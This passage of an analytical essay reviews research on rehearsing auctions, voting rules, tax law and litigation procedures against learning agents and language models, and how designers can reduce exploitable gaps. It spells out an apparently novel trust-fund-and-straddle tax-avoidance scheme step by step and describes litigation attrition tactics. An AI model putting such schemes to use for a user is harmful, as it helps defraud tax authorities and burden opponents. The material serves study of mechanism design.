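When bidders were sufficiently unsure of each other's values, handling licences individually could make the auction longer and raise more revenue. Bidders learned not to switch at the same time as a rival, so they kept competing for the small licences while prices rose. Simulated bidders who simply asked for the most profitable bundle at current prices ran into the failed swap and often left a licence unsold, which made the same rule look worse for revenue.

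A government that rehearsed with these simpler bidders would have picked the wrong rule for raising revenue. This matters for the coverage premise because using agents that search for better strategies changed which rule looked best for revenue. Designers do rehearse with simpler bidders. For example, the simulations of the FCC's incentive auction assumed honest bidding.

The answer changed again with a third bidder, a fifth small licence and faster price rises, and handling whole bidders now gave longer auctions and more revenue. It was also much harder to tell whether the bidders had finished learning. After eight hours of training, d'Eon and colleagues allowed an hour to check each result for profitable deviations. The check finished in only 46 of 100 runs of the record-keeping method, and those 46 looked sound. The neural network mostly failed with settings that had worked well in the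 smaller auction. In almost every neural network run the researchers could check, the bidders' combined regret was at least 30 times the limit set for the smaller auction.

What bidders knew about each other also affected the results. When each bidder knew the other's values exactly, the two rules gave the same revenue in most of the two-bidder auctions. A designer who had simplified the simulation by giving every bidder full information would have concluded that the choice of rule was unimportant.

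Simplifications can also create exploits that the real auction does not have. At one point d'Eon and colleagues capped the number of rounds and penalised every bidder if the auction reached the cap. Weak bidders who would otherwise have won nothing learned to exploit the cap by threatening to keep bidding until the auction reached it, which forced stronger bidders to concede a licence.

The study did not compare the learned bidding with how real telecoms companies bid. That comparison would be difficult because a country holds a major spectrum auction only every few years and usually changes the rules in between.

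### Bidders that settle on low bids

Online advertising is easier to rehearse, because the same bidders meet thousands of times a day and already use software to bid. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studies two bidding programs that each value an item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program keeps a running estimate of every bid's long-run payoff, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The programs have no information about the rules, keep no record of individual past rounds, and do not communicate.

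After a million auctions, revenue averaged 0.95 when the winner paid the losing bid (a second-price auction) and 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction). Standard theory predicts 0.95 for a single auction of either kind.

The low bids are odd because each program could do better in the next auction by raising its bid. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. A program that moved to 0.35 would win every time and earn 0.65. The programs do find this higher bid, but the gain does not last because the loser tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Both then earn slightly less than they did at 0.30. Each still has a high estimate for 0.30 from the earlier period, so they eventually return to it. If they had competed up to 0.95, each would earn only 0.025.

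In a second-price auction, a winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, because it pays the same however far it outbids its rival. In a first-price auction, a winner learns to lower its bid until it is just above the loser's. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations, such as the lack of a dominant strategy in first-price auctions, and found the most support for this one.

The remedy was to tell both programs, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The programs use this to update their estimates for every bid, including those they did not make. If a rival has moved up to 0.35, the feedback shows that 0.30 would have lost, and the program sharply lowers its estimate for 0.30. Bids rose to about 0.90, as high as the coarse steps allowed. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules.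 This shows that the remedy is practical, but Google changed the auction format and the feedback at the same time, so the switch is not a clean test of either.

These results show a gap in empirical game-theoretic analysis. If the strategies in its table are single bids, the analysis will reject a pair of bids at 0.30 as unstable and predict revenue of 0.95. The seller would then lose three-quarters of that revenue to behaviour the analysis had ruled out. To detect this behaviour, the designer has to let the programs learn over many auctions or include whole learning programs as strategies in the table.

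Banchio and Skrzypacz searched further and found that the low bids persisted through 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped experimenting. The low bids also persisted with a third bidder if the programs gave enough weight to future profits. When the programs could also bid zero or less, they never settled on those bids, but the lowest positive bid became more common because it now won more often while they were experimenting.

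They also warn that the remedy may not last. Their programs had no memory of past bids. More sophisticated programs could use the extra feedback to monitor each other and take turns winning, and the remedy would then make collusion easier. A designer who tested the feedback only on simple programs would not learn this until bidders switched to more sophisticated ones.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

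A rehearsal for human participants needs agents that make human mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran five language models through seven auction formats and compared their bids with those people made in decades of laboratory experiments. They measured how far bids were from the theoretical best, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The table shows four of the formats. In the "common value" auctions, the item is worth the same to everybody but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value, so the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most.

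| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 14.8% |

The same formats are hard for GPT-4o and Gemini as for people, though the sizes of their errors differ. In eight of the ten possible pairings of the five private-value formats, the harder format was the same for GPT-4o as for people. But GPT-4o's errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions, about 92 per cent of people's dishonest bids are above their value, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's errors were below it. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue would therefore expect less than theory predicts, whereas people's overbidding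 would bring in more.

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when values were private. This makes it a poor guide to how people bid, because it makes few of the mistakes they make. In the clock auctions it stated the right strategy but never completed the round-by-round bidding, so there were no bids to analyse. Under the testing argument, designers need agents as strong as those the participants use, but here a stronger agent would have made the forecast of human bidding worse. A designer who expects both people and AI agents to bid needs to rehearse with both.

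Shah and colleagues then tested two predictions. In laboratory experiments, people bid more honestly in a sealed second-price auction if the instructions describe it as a rising clock. The same wording cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. In simulated eBay-style auctions with a fixed closing time, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. Real bidders also bid late more often on eBay than on Amazon's early auction site, where late bids extended the auction.

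The GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar study with people. Shah and colleagues recommend using several models to screen candidate designs, then testing those that pass on people. They reconstructed their human figures from published averages, so small differences between the columns mean little. The bidders had one attempt each at simple, well-known auctions, so the results show how they play but not whether they could find an exploit.

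Language models may also vary too little. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), people and models played sellers who set a minimum price in second-price auctions. The models set lower minimums on average, made higher total profits, and differed less from one another than people did. A mechanism can fail because of one unusual participant, and a rehearsal with a hundred near-identical agents is unlikely to include that participant.

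One way round this is to model the simulated participants on real ones. Koster and colleagues at DeepMind did so in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people with unequal endowments chose how much to pay into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people contributed and voted, then trained a neural network to find a rule that the simulated players would vote for. New groups of people played under this rule and under human-designed rules, and a majority preferred the learned one. It rewarded players for the share of their endowment they contributed, and gave very little to those who contributed less than about half.

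This is strong evidence on the information premise, because the designers learned what they needed by watching people play and then checked the result on new players. It is weaker evidence on coverage, because simulated players that imitate people will reproduce tricks people have already used but are not built to discover new ones. The new players also had only a short online game in which to find tricks, and no AI agents to help them search.

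### Tax schemes from language models

The Shelter Check proposal needs a model that can invent tax schemes and recognise which ones work. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested these abilities separately on 36 schemes that American taxpayers had used or could have used. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The list leaves out details that a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer spent at least nine hours per scheme working out the steps.

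For each scheme, the researchers also wrote a broken version by replacing one step so that the scheme no longer saved any tax. They asked four models whether each version was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for trying it. No expert would have accepted any of the broken versions.

| Model | Real schemes accepted | Broken schemes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
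| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

If a search produced 1,000 candidate schemes and 10 of them would work, o3 would, at these rates, pass nearly all of the 10 and about 330 of the other 990. A lawyer would then have to read about 340 schemes to find the working ones. Broken schemes from a real search might be easier to spot, since the broken ones in this test differed from working ones by a single step. When asked whether a scheme was legally *correct*, the three reasoning models accepted none of the broken versions. But the researchers had rewritten those versions until the models rejected them all, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

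In the test of invention, two older models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to produce a complete scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Neither had to pick out the relevant provisions from the rest of tax law, the step that needs billions of comparisons in the Shelter Check proposal. But each model had only one attempt per case, so the scores understate what the same models could find with repeated attempts.

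One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, and is probably the published tax strategy mentioned earlier. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its investors, and a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund, and one side of the straddle has gained $1 million while the other has lost $1 million.

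1. The fund closes the losing side. The taxpayer reports 90 per cent of the loss, or $900,000.
2. The other investors put in more money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 per cent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side. The taxpayer reports 10 per cent of the gain, or $100,000.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $800,000 to set against other income, although the straddle as a whole lost nothing. Congress had restricted the use of straddles to create losses, but the scheme avoids the restriction by closing both sides in the same year. The researchers searched case law and IRS documents for an earlier version and found none.

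This gives the coverage premise limited support, since a model found something that specialists had apparently not published. But nobody can tell whether a private adviser already knew of it. The researchers shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers but published only five, to avoid helping anyone build such a tool for taxpayers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and anyone could use them. Taxpayers' advisers now have much stronger models, so a treasury should expect those models to score at least this well.

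### Searching tax law as code

False alarms would be less of a problem if a computer could calculate the tax due under each scheme. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a small system that does this. They translated a dozen pieces of company and tax law into code and modelled a company that earns $1.13 billion from customers in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. A search program could then create subsidiaries in those countries or in Bermuda, and license or transfer the company's patent among them.

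The researchers can spot a loophole without knowing in advance what it looks like. Every complete plan involves selling the same products to the same customers, so profits after tax should be about the same. If the program ranks thousands of plans by profit and the figures drop in sharp steps, something in the law is rewarding some plans for their legal structure alone. The researchers then count how often each provision appears in the most profitable plans. Two Dutch provisions appeared about 2.9 times per plan in the top group and at most 0.6 times in the others.

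A second program looked for a common structure in the profitable plans. It found an Irish company managed from Bermuda that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest. This is the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax from about 2000 to 2020. The rules it learned caught about two-thirds of the high-profit plans, and about five in six of the plans they caught were in fact high-profit. (The paper reports a "sensitivity" of 99 per cent, which would mean that the rules caught nearly all of them, but its other figures fit only if that label and another have been swapped.)

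The researchers knew about the scheme when they chose which laws to translate, so the experiment shows that the search can find a loophole once the right provisions are in the code, but not that anyone would have included those provisions in 1999. Translation is also the slowest step. Fratrič and colleagues tried using language models for it, but even the larger ones were not reliable enough. A treasury using this method would have good coverage of the laws it had translated but no coverage of the others.

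### Measuring the wrong thing

A party to a lawsuit can use procedural rules to wear down its opponent. Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, simulated lawsuits in which a plaintiff and a defendant choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Code determines which moves the rules allow and what they cost, and a simulated judge rules on motions and may impose sanctions. In one pattern that emerged, a party repeatedly made moderate requests for documents, each too small to draw a penalty, and offered to settle between requests as the other side's costs rose.

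Badhe compared four kinds of litigant by win rate and by an "exploit score". The score combines delay, pressure to settle weak cases, the opponent's costs relative to the litigant's own, and a penalty for incurring sanctions.

| Litigant | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Learned tactics, GPT-4o picks the move | 57% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
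| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Fixed hand-written rules | 25% | 40.0 | 8.3 |

The litigant with the highest exploit score won least often. Part of the score is the opponent's costs divided by the litigant's own, so a litigant that spends almost nothing can get a very high ratio without doing much damage. A court that used this score to decide which tactics to ban would focus on those of the litigant that was losing.

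The win rates also need careful interpretation. The trained litigant had practised only against the hand-written rules, and in the round-robin tournament it had an advantage only over that opponent. As with the Go programs, success against a familiar opponent is weak evidence of success against a new one.

Badhe concludes that stricter sanctions reduce exploitation, but the paper's figures do not support this. As the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average exploit score went from 24.6 to 25.7, a change well within the margin of error. A designer who acted on the conclusion would have adopted a fix that had no measurable effect in the simulation. Badhe acknowledges that the simulation has not been compared with real cases, so it cannot yet show how common these tactics are or how judges would respond to them.

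### The CRV loans on Aave

The mechanism behind Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, was rehearsed and then faced a determined participant with real money. Users deposit one kind of token as collateral and borrow another. If a loan becomes too large relative to its collateral, anybody may repay part of it and take some of the collateral at a discount. This works as long as the collateral is worth more than the tokens needed to repay the loan.

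Aave's token holders vote on how much users can borrow against each kind of collateral. They took advice from Gauntlet, a firm that simulated how borrowers and liquidators (people who repay risky loans in exchange for discounted collateral) would react to price changes.

In November 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, deposited tens of millions of dollars in a dollar-pegged token. Over about a week he borrowed CRV, the token of an exchange called Curve, and sold it. At the peak he owed about 92 million CRV, worth roughly $60 million. The price fell at first and then rose sharply, and his debt outgrew the limit. Liquidators had to buy CRV to repay it, which pushed the price up further. They cleared most of the loan before the collateral ran out, leaving Aave with a shortfall of about 2.6 million CRV, worth around $1.6 million. Gauntlet estimated that Eisenberg had lost about $10 million.

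Suppose a borrower deposits $100 and borrows 70 tokens at $1 each. If the price rises to $1.50 before anyone can act, repaying the loan costs $105. No liquidator will pay $105 for $100 of collateral, so the lender bears the $5 shortfall. In a deep market, liquidators would have acted when the price reached perhaps $1.20. But if the loan is large compared with the number of tokens on sale, the liquidators' own purchases can push the price too high for repaying to be worthwhile.

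The danger for the designer was a single borrower big enough to move the price that the rules depended on. Simulated borrowers who take prices as given cannot reveal this danger, however many price movements the simulation covers. The simulation left out borrowers who could move the price, and more computing power would not have fixed that. A month earlier, Eisenberg had taken more than $100 million from Mango Markets, another lending service, by driving up the price of its token, and he had said publicly that he did it, so a lack of information was not the main problem either.

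If Gauntlet's estimate of his loss is right, Eisenberg's trade was not an exploit in the sense used here, because it lost him money, though he may have profited from bets elsewhere. A test that looked only for profitable strategies would have missed it, just as it would miss a buyer who drops a bid by mistake and costs the seller its revenue. Aave needed to know how much any borrower could cost it, including one who misjudged the market.

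Within days, Aave's token holders took Gauntlet's advice and froze several thinly traded markets so that nobody could open such loans there. They did not need to work out which other strategies might have succeeded in those markets.

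## Changing the rules so that less search is needed

If a designer cannot search as hard as the participants, one option is to leave them less to find. In the story of Paddy and Brian, Anderson considers how a defender might avoid having to out-search every attacker. The defender benefits only slightly if few bugs are serious. If 1 per cent of bugs let an attacker in, Paddy needs a hundred times as many hours to find one of these, but he can recruit a hundred volunteers. Changing the software helps more. If half the serious bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into part of its memory than will fit, a new compiler (the tool that translates source code for the machine) might remove all of these overflows. Developers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

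Suppose a mechanism has 100 exploits and one rule change removes 50 of them. If both sides then search equally hard, the designer's worst-case expected number of misses falls from 25 to 12.5. To get the same result by search alone, the designer would have to search about two and a half times as hard as the participants. The rule change also blocks variations that nobody has found yet.

### A different payment rule

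Buyer A's trick in the two-unit auction works because A pays less for its first unit when it gives up the second. The seller can remove this advantage by charging each winner the value that the other buyers lose because of its bids. If A wins both units, B loses the chance to get a unit worth *b*, so A pays *b* in total. A's profit is then 20 − *b*, compared with 10 if it bids for one unit. Since *b* is never above 10, A cannot gain by withholding, and the seller can be sure of this without knowing *b*.

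The table shows the seller's revenue when A knows *b* and makes its most profitable bid.

| *b* | A's bid, old rule | Revenue, old rule | Revenue, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | one unit | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | one unit | 0 | 8 |

Whether the seller should switch to the new rule depends on how much A knows about *b*. If every *b* between 0 and 10 is equally likely and A learns *b* before bidding, the old rule brings in 2.5 on average and the new rule brings in 5. If A knows only the range and bids honestly, the old rule brings in 10 and the new rule still brings in 5.

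The new rule can also look unfair. If A's second unit is worth 7 to A and B will pay up to 8 for a unit, each buyer wins one. A pays nothing, because B gets a unit whether or not A takes part, while B pays 7 for an identical unit.

Economists call the general version of this rule VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, explain why sellers of several items rarely use it. VCG can bring in little or no revenue even when many bidders compete, and it may encourage collusion. Rules under which bidders can sometimes gain by lying are often easier to explain and reveal less about what each bidder would have paid. The US Treasury has sold securities under such rules since 1929.

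Some authorities have accepted the drawbacks of a rule that rewards honesty. In Boston, parents who learned to misreport their preferences could get better school places than those who did not. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) recount in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* that the city replaced this system with one in which honesty was optimal, to make school assignment fairer.

Anderson's other suggestion, to make the critical part small enough to examine fully, would mean giving buyers fewer choices. The seller could offer both units as a single lot, accept whole-number bids from 0 to 20, and charge the winner the losing bid. A buyer has 21 possible values and 21 possible bids, and faces 21 possible rival bids. A computer can check all 9,261 combinations almost instantly and confirm that a buyer never gains by misstating its value. But the seller can no longer split the units.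 If A values its first unit at 10 and its second at only 2, and B would pay 8 for a unit, giving one to each buyer produces a total value of 18. The single lot goes to A, for a total value of 12.

Anderson doubted that software companies would accept a similar sacrifice. A minimal core makes applications harder to write, and the companies compete to attract developers. Mechanism designers have their own reasons for complexity. A government that wants to place some spectrum licences with minority-owned firms cannot sell everything as one lot.

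### Computing regret exactly

If the rules must stay complicated, a designer can sometimes replace the search with a proof. Gradient searches give only a lower bound on a learned auction's regret, but Curry, Goldstein and colleagues showed how to compute the true regret for small auctions that follow the RegretNet approach.

Their method uses the fact that most units in the neural network are either on, passing on their input when it is positive, or off, outputting zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network's outputs are linear functions of the bids, and a standard solver can find the best bid exactly. An integer program represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The solver works through the combinations of states, discarding groups of them when it can show that no bid in the group beats the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has shown that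 no misreport beats the best bid it found.

They had to redesign the auction to make this possible. The component that divides each item among the bidders uses a curved function that an integer program cannot represent, so they replaced it with one made of straight segments. RegretNet also guarantees that no honest bidder pays more than its winnings are worth, but enforcing this involves multiplying variables together, which slows the solver. With one bidder and two items, checking a case took 7.2 seconds on average with the guarantee and 0.03 seconds without it. The version without it overcharged bidders in about 5 per cent of cases, though by tiny amounts. The redesigned auctions also earned less revenue and had higher regret than the original RegretNet.

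The table shows results for the version without the guarantee. Bidders valued each item between 0 and 1.

| Bidders | Items | Average true regret | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 0.011 | 5.5 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 0.021 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 0.024 | 72 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | 0.034 | 161 seconds |

(The two-bidder, two-item row gives the figures for the first bidder.) In the cases with one item fewer, Curry and colleagues also ran a gradient search, which found between 53 and 84 per cent of the true regret on average, although the two methods used different random samples of values. A few cases had regret of about 0.1, far above the average. The best false bid was often far from the honest one even when it gained the bidder little, so a small regret does not mean that bids will be close to honest.

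Each check covers one bidder with one set of values and one set of rival bids. Testing an auction with three bidders and three items on 200 sets of values takes 600 checks, or about 12 hours on the desktop computer they used. The gradient search took 217 hours for auctions with five bidders and ten items, which are much larger than any they certified.

Exact answers for the sampled cases leave all other cases unchecked. Curry and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that a learned auction may have very large regret for a tiny share of possible values. A designer who certifies only a random sample of values can easily miss that share.

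GemNet, which the survey describes as the state of the art, closes this gap by changing the auction. Each bidder receives its favourite option from a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, so it cannot gain by misreporting its values. Two bidders' favourite options could include the same item, so after training, GemNet uses integer programs to adjust the prices until this cannot happen for any possible set of values. This takes considerable computation. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) avoids that step by using a narrower family of auctions in which honesty is always optimal, but the auction with the highest revenue may lie outside that family.

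### Checking bidders who are not honest

Many auctions are not designed for honest bidding, so a designer needs to check other strategies. In a first-price auction, for example, everybody bids below their value. Balcan and colleagues' method of samples and grids checks only honest bidding. Pieroth and Sandholm extend it to estimate how far these other strategies are from an equilibrium. The extended method covers several kinds of multi-item auction, provided that bids rise neither too steeply nor too slowly with values.

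Pieroth and Sandholm also allow for bidders whose values are linked. If an oil company's survey suggests a rich field, its rivals' surveys probably do too, so the company can use its own value to help predict the bids it will face. A designer will almost never have two samples in which a bidder has exactly the same value, so Pieroth and Sandholm group similar values together. Narrower groups make the rivals' likely behaviour more similar within each group but leave fewer samples in each. More samples reduce the sampling error but not the error from grouping unlike cases. The guarantee is also weaker than it is for independent values, because it limits what a bidder can gain on average across its possible values rather than at every value.

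Proofs can contain mistakes. Balcan and colleagues had published a similar guarantee for linked values, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it was wrong.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate of zero regret rules out profitable lies by one bidder acting alone, but not by two acting together. Suppose a seller offers two units under the new payment rule. A large buyer wants both or neither and values the pair at 10. Two small buyers each want one unit and value it at 4.

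| Small buyers' bids | Who wins | Small buyers' profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | large buyer | 0 and 0 | 8 |
| 10 and 4 | small buyers | −2 and 4 | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | small buyers | 4 and 4 | 0 |

If one small buyer exaggerates, it wins but pays 6 for a unit worth 4. If both exaggerate, neither pays anything, because each one's bid is high enough to beat the large buyer without the other's help. The seller loses all its revenue, and the units go to buyers who value them less. Each bidder's regret for bidding honestly is still exactly zero, so a designer has to search over pairs of bidders to find this exploit. With 20 bidders there are 190 pairs, and there are many more larger groups to check.

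A bidder's holdings outside the auction cause a similar problem. In the example with buyers A and B, with *b* at 8 and the new payment rule, A pays 8 for two units if it bids honestly, and earns 12. If it bids for only one unit, it pays nothing and earns 10. But suppose a side contract pays A 1 for every 1 that its average price falls. Bidding for one unit lowers that price from 4 to zero, so the contract pays A 4. A now earns 14 by withholding, 2 more than by bidding honestly, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to zero. The proof that A cannot gain was correct, but it covered only what A earns inside the auction.

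A certificate for an equilibrium also assumes that the other bidders play their equilibrium strategies. The simple bidding programs in repeated first-price auctions settled on low bids and never reached the equilibrium of a single auction, so a proof about that equilibrium would not have protected the seller.

### Making exploits hard to compute

A designer might leave an exploit in place but make it too hard to find. Researchers have studied this idea mainly in voting, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable method of combining ranked ballots sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

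For example, three voters rank four candidates, W, X, Y and Z, under the Borda method, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Two voters rank them Y, X, Z, W, and the third ranks them X, Y, Z, W. If everybody votes honestly, Y beats X by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves Y to the bottom of the ballot, Y drops to 6 points and X wins.

This voter can try all 24 rankings of four candidates, but 20 candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so the voter would need a shortcut. According to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed in 1989 that this difficulty might protect elections, because a profitable lie may exist but be too hard to compute. Researchers later proved that manipulating various voting methods is NP-hard. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation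 Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that designers could add such hardness deliberately by putting one elimination round before the main vote.

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so a quick method may still solve the manipulation problem in nearly all the elections people actually hold. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* proves several hardness results but calls NP-hardness only a weak guarantee. By the time Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) surveyed two decades of this research in *AI's War on Manipulation*, a series of theoretical results suggested that manipulation was often easy. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010) looked for elections that are hard to manipulate in practice, and the results made him doubt that complexity was a barrier at all.

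The case against the barrier was incomplete. Many of the results on easy manipulation applied only under narrow conditions, and *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argued that some of them did not prove what people thought they did. It also defended worst-case hardness by arguing that the manipulators would be software agents, which had neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. That was a fair description of software in 2008, but current agents are much better at guessing where to search for solutions, even though they still cannot solve every NP-hard problem.

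Faster computers alone would not make a truly hard manipulation problem practical to solve. If each extra candidate doubles the work, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a manipulator handle only about ten more candidates. Stronger agents are a threat because they may find shortcuts that work on typical cases. Protection that relies on manipulations being hard to find can fail suddenly, as it did for the learned auction RegretFormer when a better-designed search found misreports that earlier searches had missed.

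*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) measured how hard manipulation is in practice by training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and limited information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each candidate first. The networks learned to manipulate Borda very profitably. They did badly against Instant Runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, although an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot could profit considerably from manipulating it. Minimax and Split Cycle, which are based on head-to-head contests between candidates, were the hardest to manipulate overall.

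These results are more useful to a designer than a proof of NP-hardness, because they concern typical elections and rank the available rules. But the ideal manipulator had full information as well as perfect computation, so we can't infer from its success against Instant Runoff how much a stronger agent with the networks' limited information could gain. The networks were also small and simple, so a designer would need to repeat the test as agents improve.

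Testing a mechanism before launch is also harder when exploits are hard to compute. If the designer cannot compute an exploit either, it cannot estimate how much damage the exploit would do. It may also mistake its failure to find one for evidence that the participants will fail too.

### Letting participants submit their searches

Limited computation can also create exploits. The VCG rule makes honesty optimal only if the auction finds the allocation with the highest total value. When bidders can bid on combinations of many items, finding that allocation is NP-hard, so the seller has to use a fast but imperfect algorithm. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that bidders can then gain by lying under essentially any sensible such algorithm. The imperfect algorithms that keep honesty optimal give absurd results, sometimes refusing an item to the only bidder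 who wants it.

Under VCG payments, a bidder's profit equals the total value of the allocation, measured by its own true values and the others' declared values, minus an amount it cannot influence. Its only reason to lie is therefore to help the algorithm find an allocation with a higher total value.

Suppose bidder 1 values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each on their own. Bidder 2 wants only the first item. The seller's algorithm considers a bid for the pair only if the bidder makes no bids for single items. Bidder 1 could hide its interest in single items to get its bid for the pair considered. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

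| Bidder 2's value | Total value, honest | Total value, lie | Bidder 1's profit, honest | Bidder 1's profit, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The lie helps in one case and hurts in the other, and bidder 1 does not know which case it is in. Nisan and Ronen's "second-chance mechanism" lets bidder 1 avoid this gamble. Each bidder submits its values and an "appeal", a program that takes everyone's declared values and outputs a different input for the algorithm.

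1. The seller publishes the algorithm and a time limit for each appeal.
2. Bidders submit their values and appeals.
3. The seller runs the algorithm on the declared values, then again on the input that each appeal suggests.
4. The seller picks the result with the highest total value according to the declared values, and charges VCG payments.

Bidder 1 can now declare its true values and submit an appeal that has the algorithm run again without bidder 1's single-item bids. It earns 1.8 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, the better result each time. With *n* bidders, the seller's total computation is roughly *n* times the time limit, as long as the algorithm itself runs within that limit.

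### Honesty relative to what a participant knows

A bidder with unlimited computation might still find a profitable lie under this mechanism, so honesty is not optimal in the usual sense. Nisan and Ronen use a weaker standard, in which an action is "feasibly dominant" if the participant knows of no situation where a different action would serve it better. They illustrate this with a chess match between programs, where nobody can compute the perfect program. Alice's choice is feasibly dominant if she knows of no program Bob could submit that would make her better off choosing differently.

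They prove that a truthful bid with a suitable appeal meets this standard if the bidder has studied only the seller's algorithm and the time limit is long enough for the appeal to repeat the bidder's reasoning. This works because, whenever the bidder knows a lie that might help, it can declare its true values and have the appeal test the lie. The auction then chooses from the honest result and all the results that the lie could have produced, and judges them by the bidder's true values.

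This is a different answer to the testing argument. The seller does not need agents as strong as the bidders', because the bidders supply their own. It also does not need to guess what bidders know, because they can use their own knowledge in their appeals. Bidders have a reason to submit what they find even without a bounty. In the example, the appeal raises both the total value and bidder 1's profit by 0.8. So if the seller wants an efficient allocation, it benefits when bidders have stronger agents.

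A seller who wants revenue benefits less from it, because the payments are still VCG payments, which can be very low. The two small buyers who both bid 10 could do the same here. The seller also has to run programs written by people with a stake in the outcome, so the software needs protection against ordinary hacking.

### When a participant knows more than it submits

The guarantee weakens if a bidder cannot fit what it knows into its appeal. For example, a bidder's agent may need a day to find the best response to a given set of rival bids, while the seller allows each appeal ten minutes. The bidder can run the agent beforehand on the bids it expects and store the answers in its appeal, but these may be useless if the actual bids differ. A longer time limit helps, but the seller must then spend more time running appeals, and this added time grows with the number of bidders. With no time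 limit, submitting the best possible appeal would be fully optimal.

A bidder may also know something about the other appeals. Nisan and Ronen acknowledge that the bidder could then benefit from lying, because false values might lead the other bidders' appeals to suggest better inputs. They extend their proof to a bidder who has studied a limited family of possible appeals, but the required time limit grows quickly. If considering the family takes about *n*² steps, the appeal may need about *n*⁴, so with 10 bidders the number of steps rises from about 100 to about 10,000. They also suggest letting bidders submit "meta-appeals" that modify the input to other bidders' appeals.

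They thought a bidder was unlikely to know much about its rivals' appeals, because the space of possible programs is huge and has no obvious structure. That assumption was reasonable when people wrote the programs. But if most bidders now ask the same AI model to write their appeals, a bidder can ask it too and get a fair idea of what the others have submitted.

Nisan and Ronen stressed that the method was untested and that experiments were needed to check whether bidders stay honest. Such experiments would need to include some bidders who use the same model and some who have side contracts. A bidder paid from outside the auction may prefer an allocation with a lower total value and leave the better one out of its appeal.
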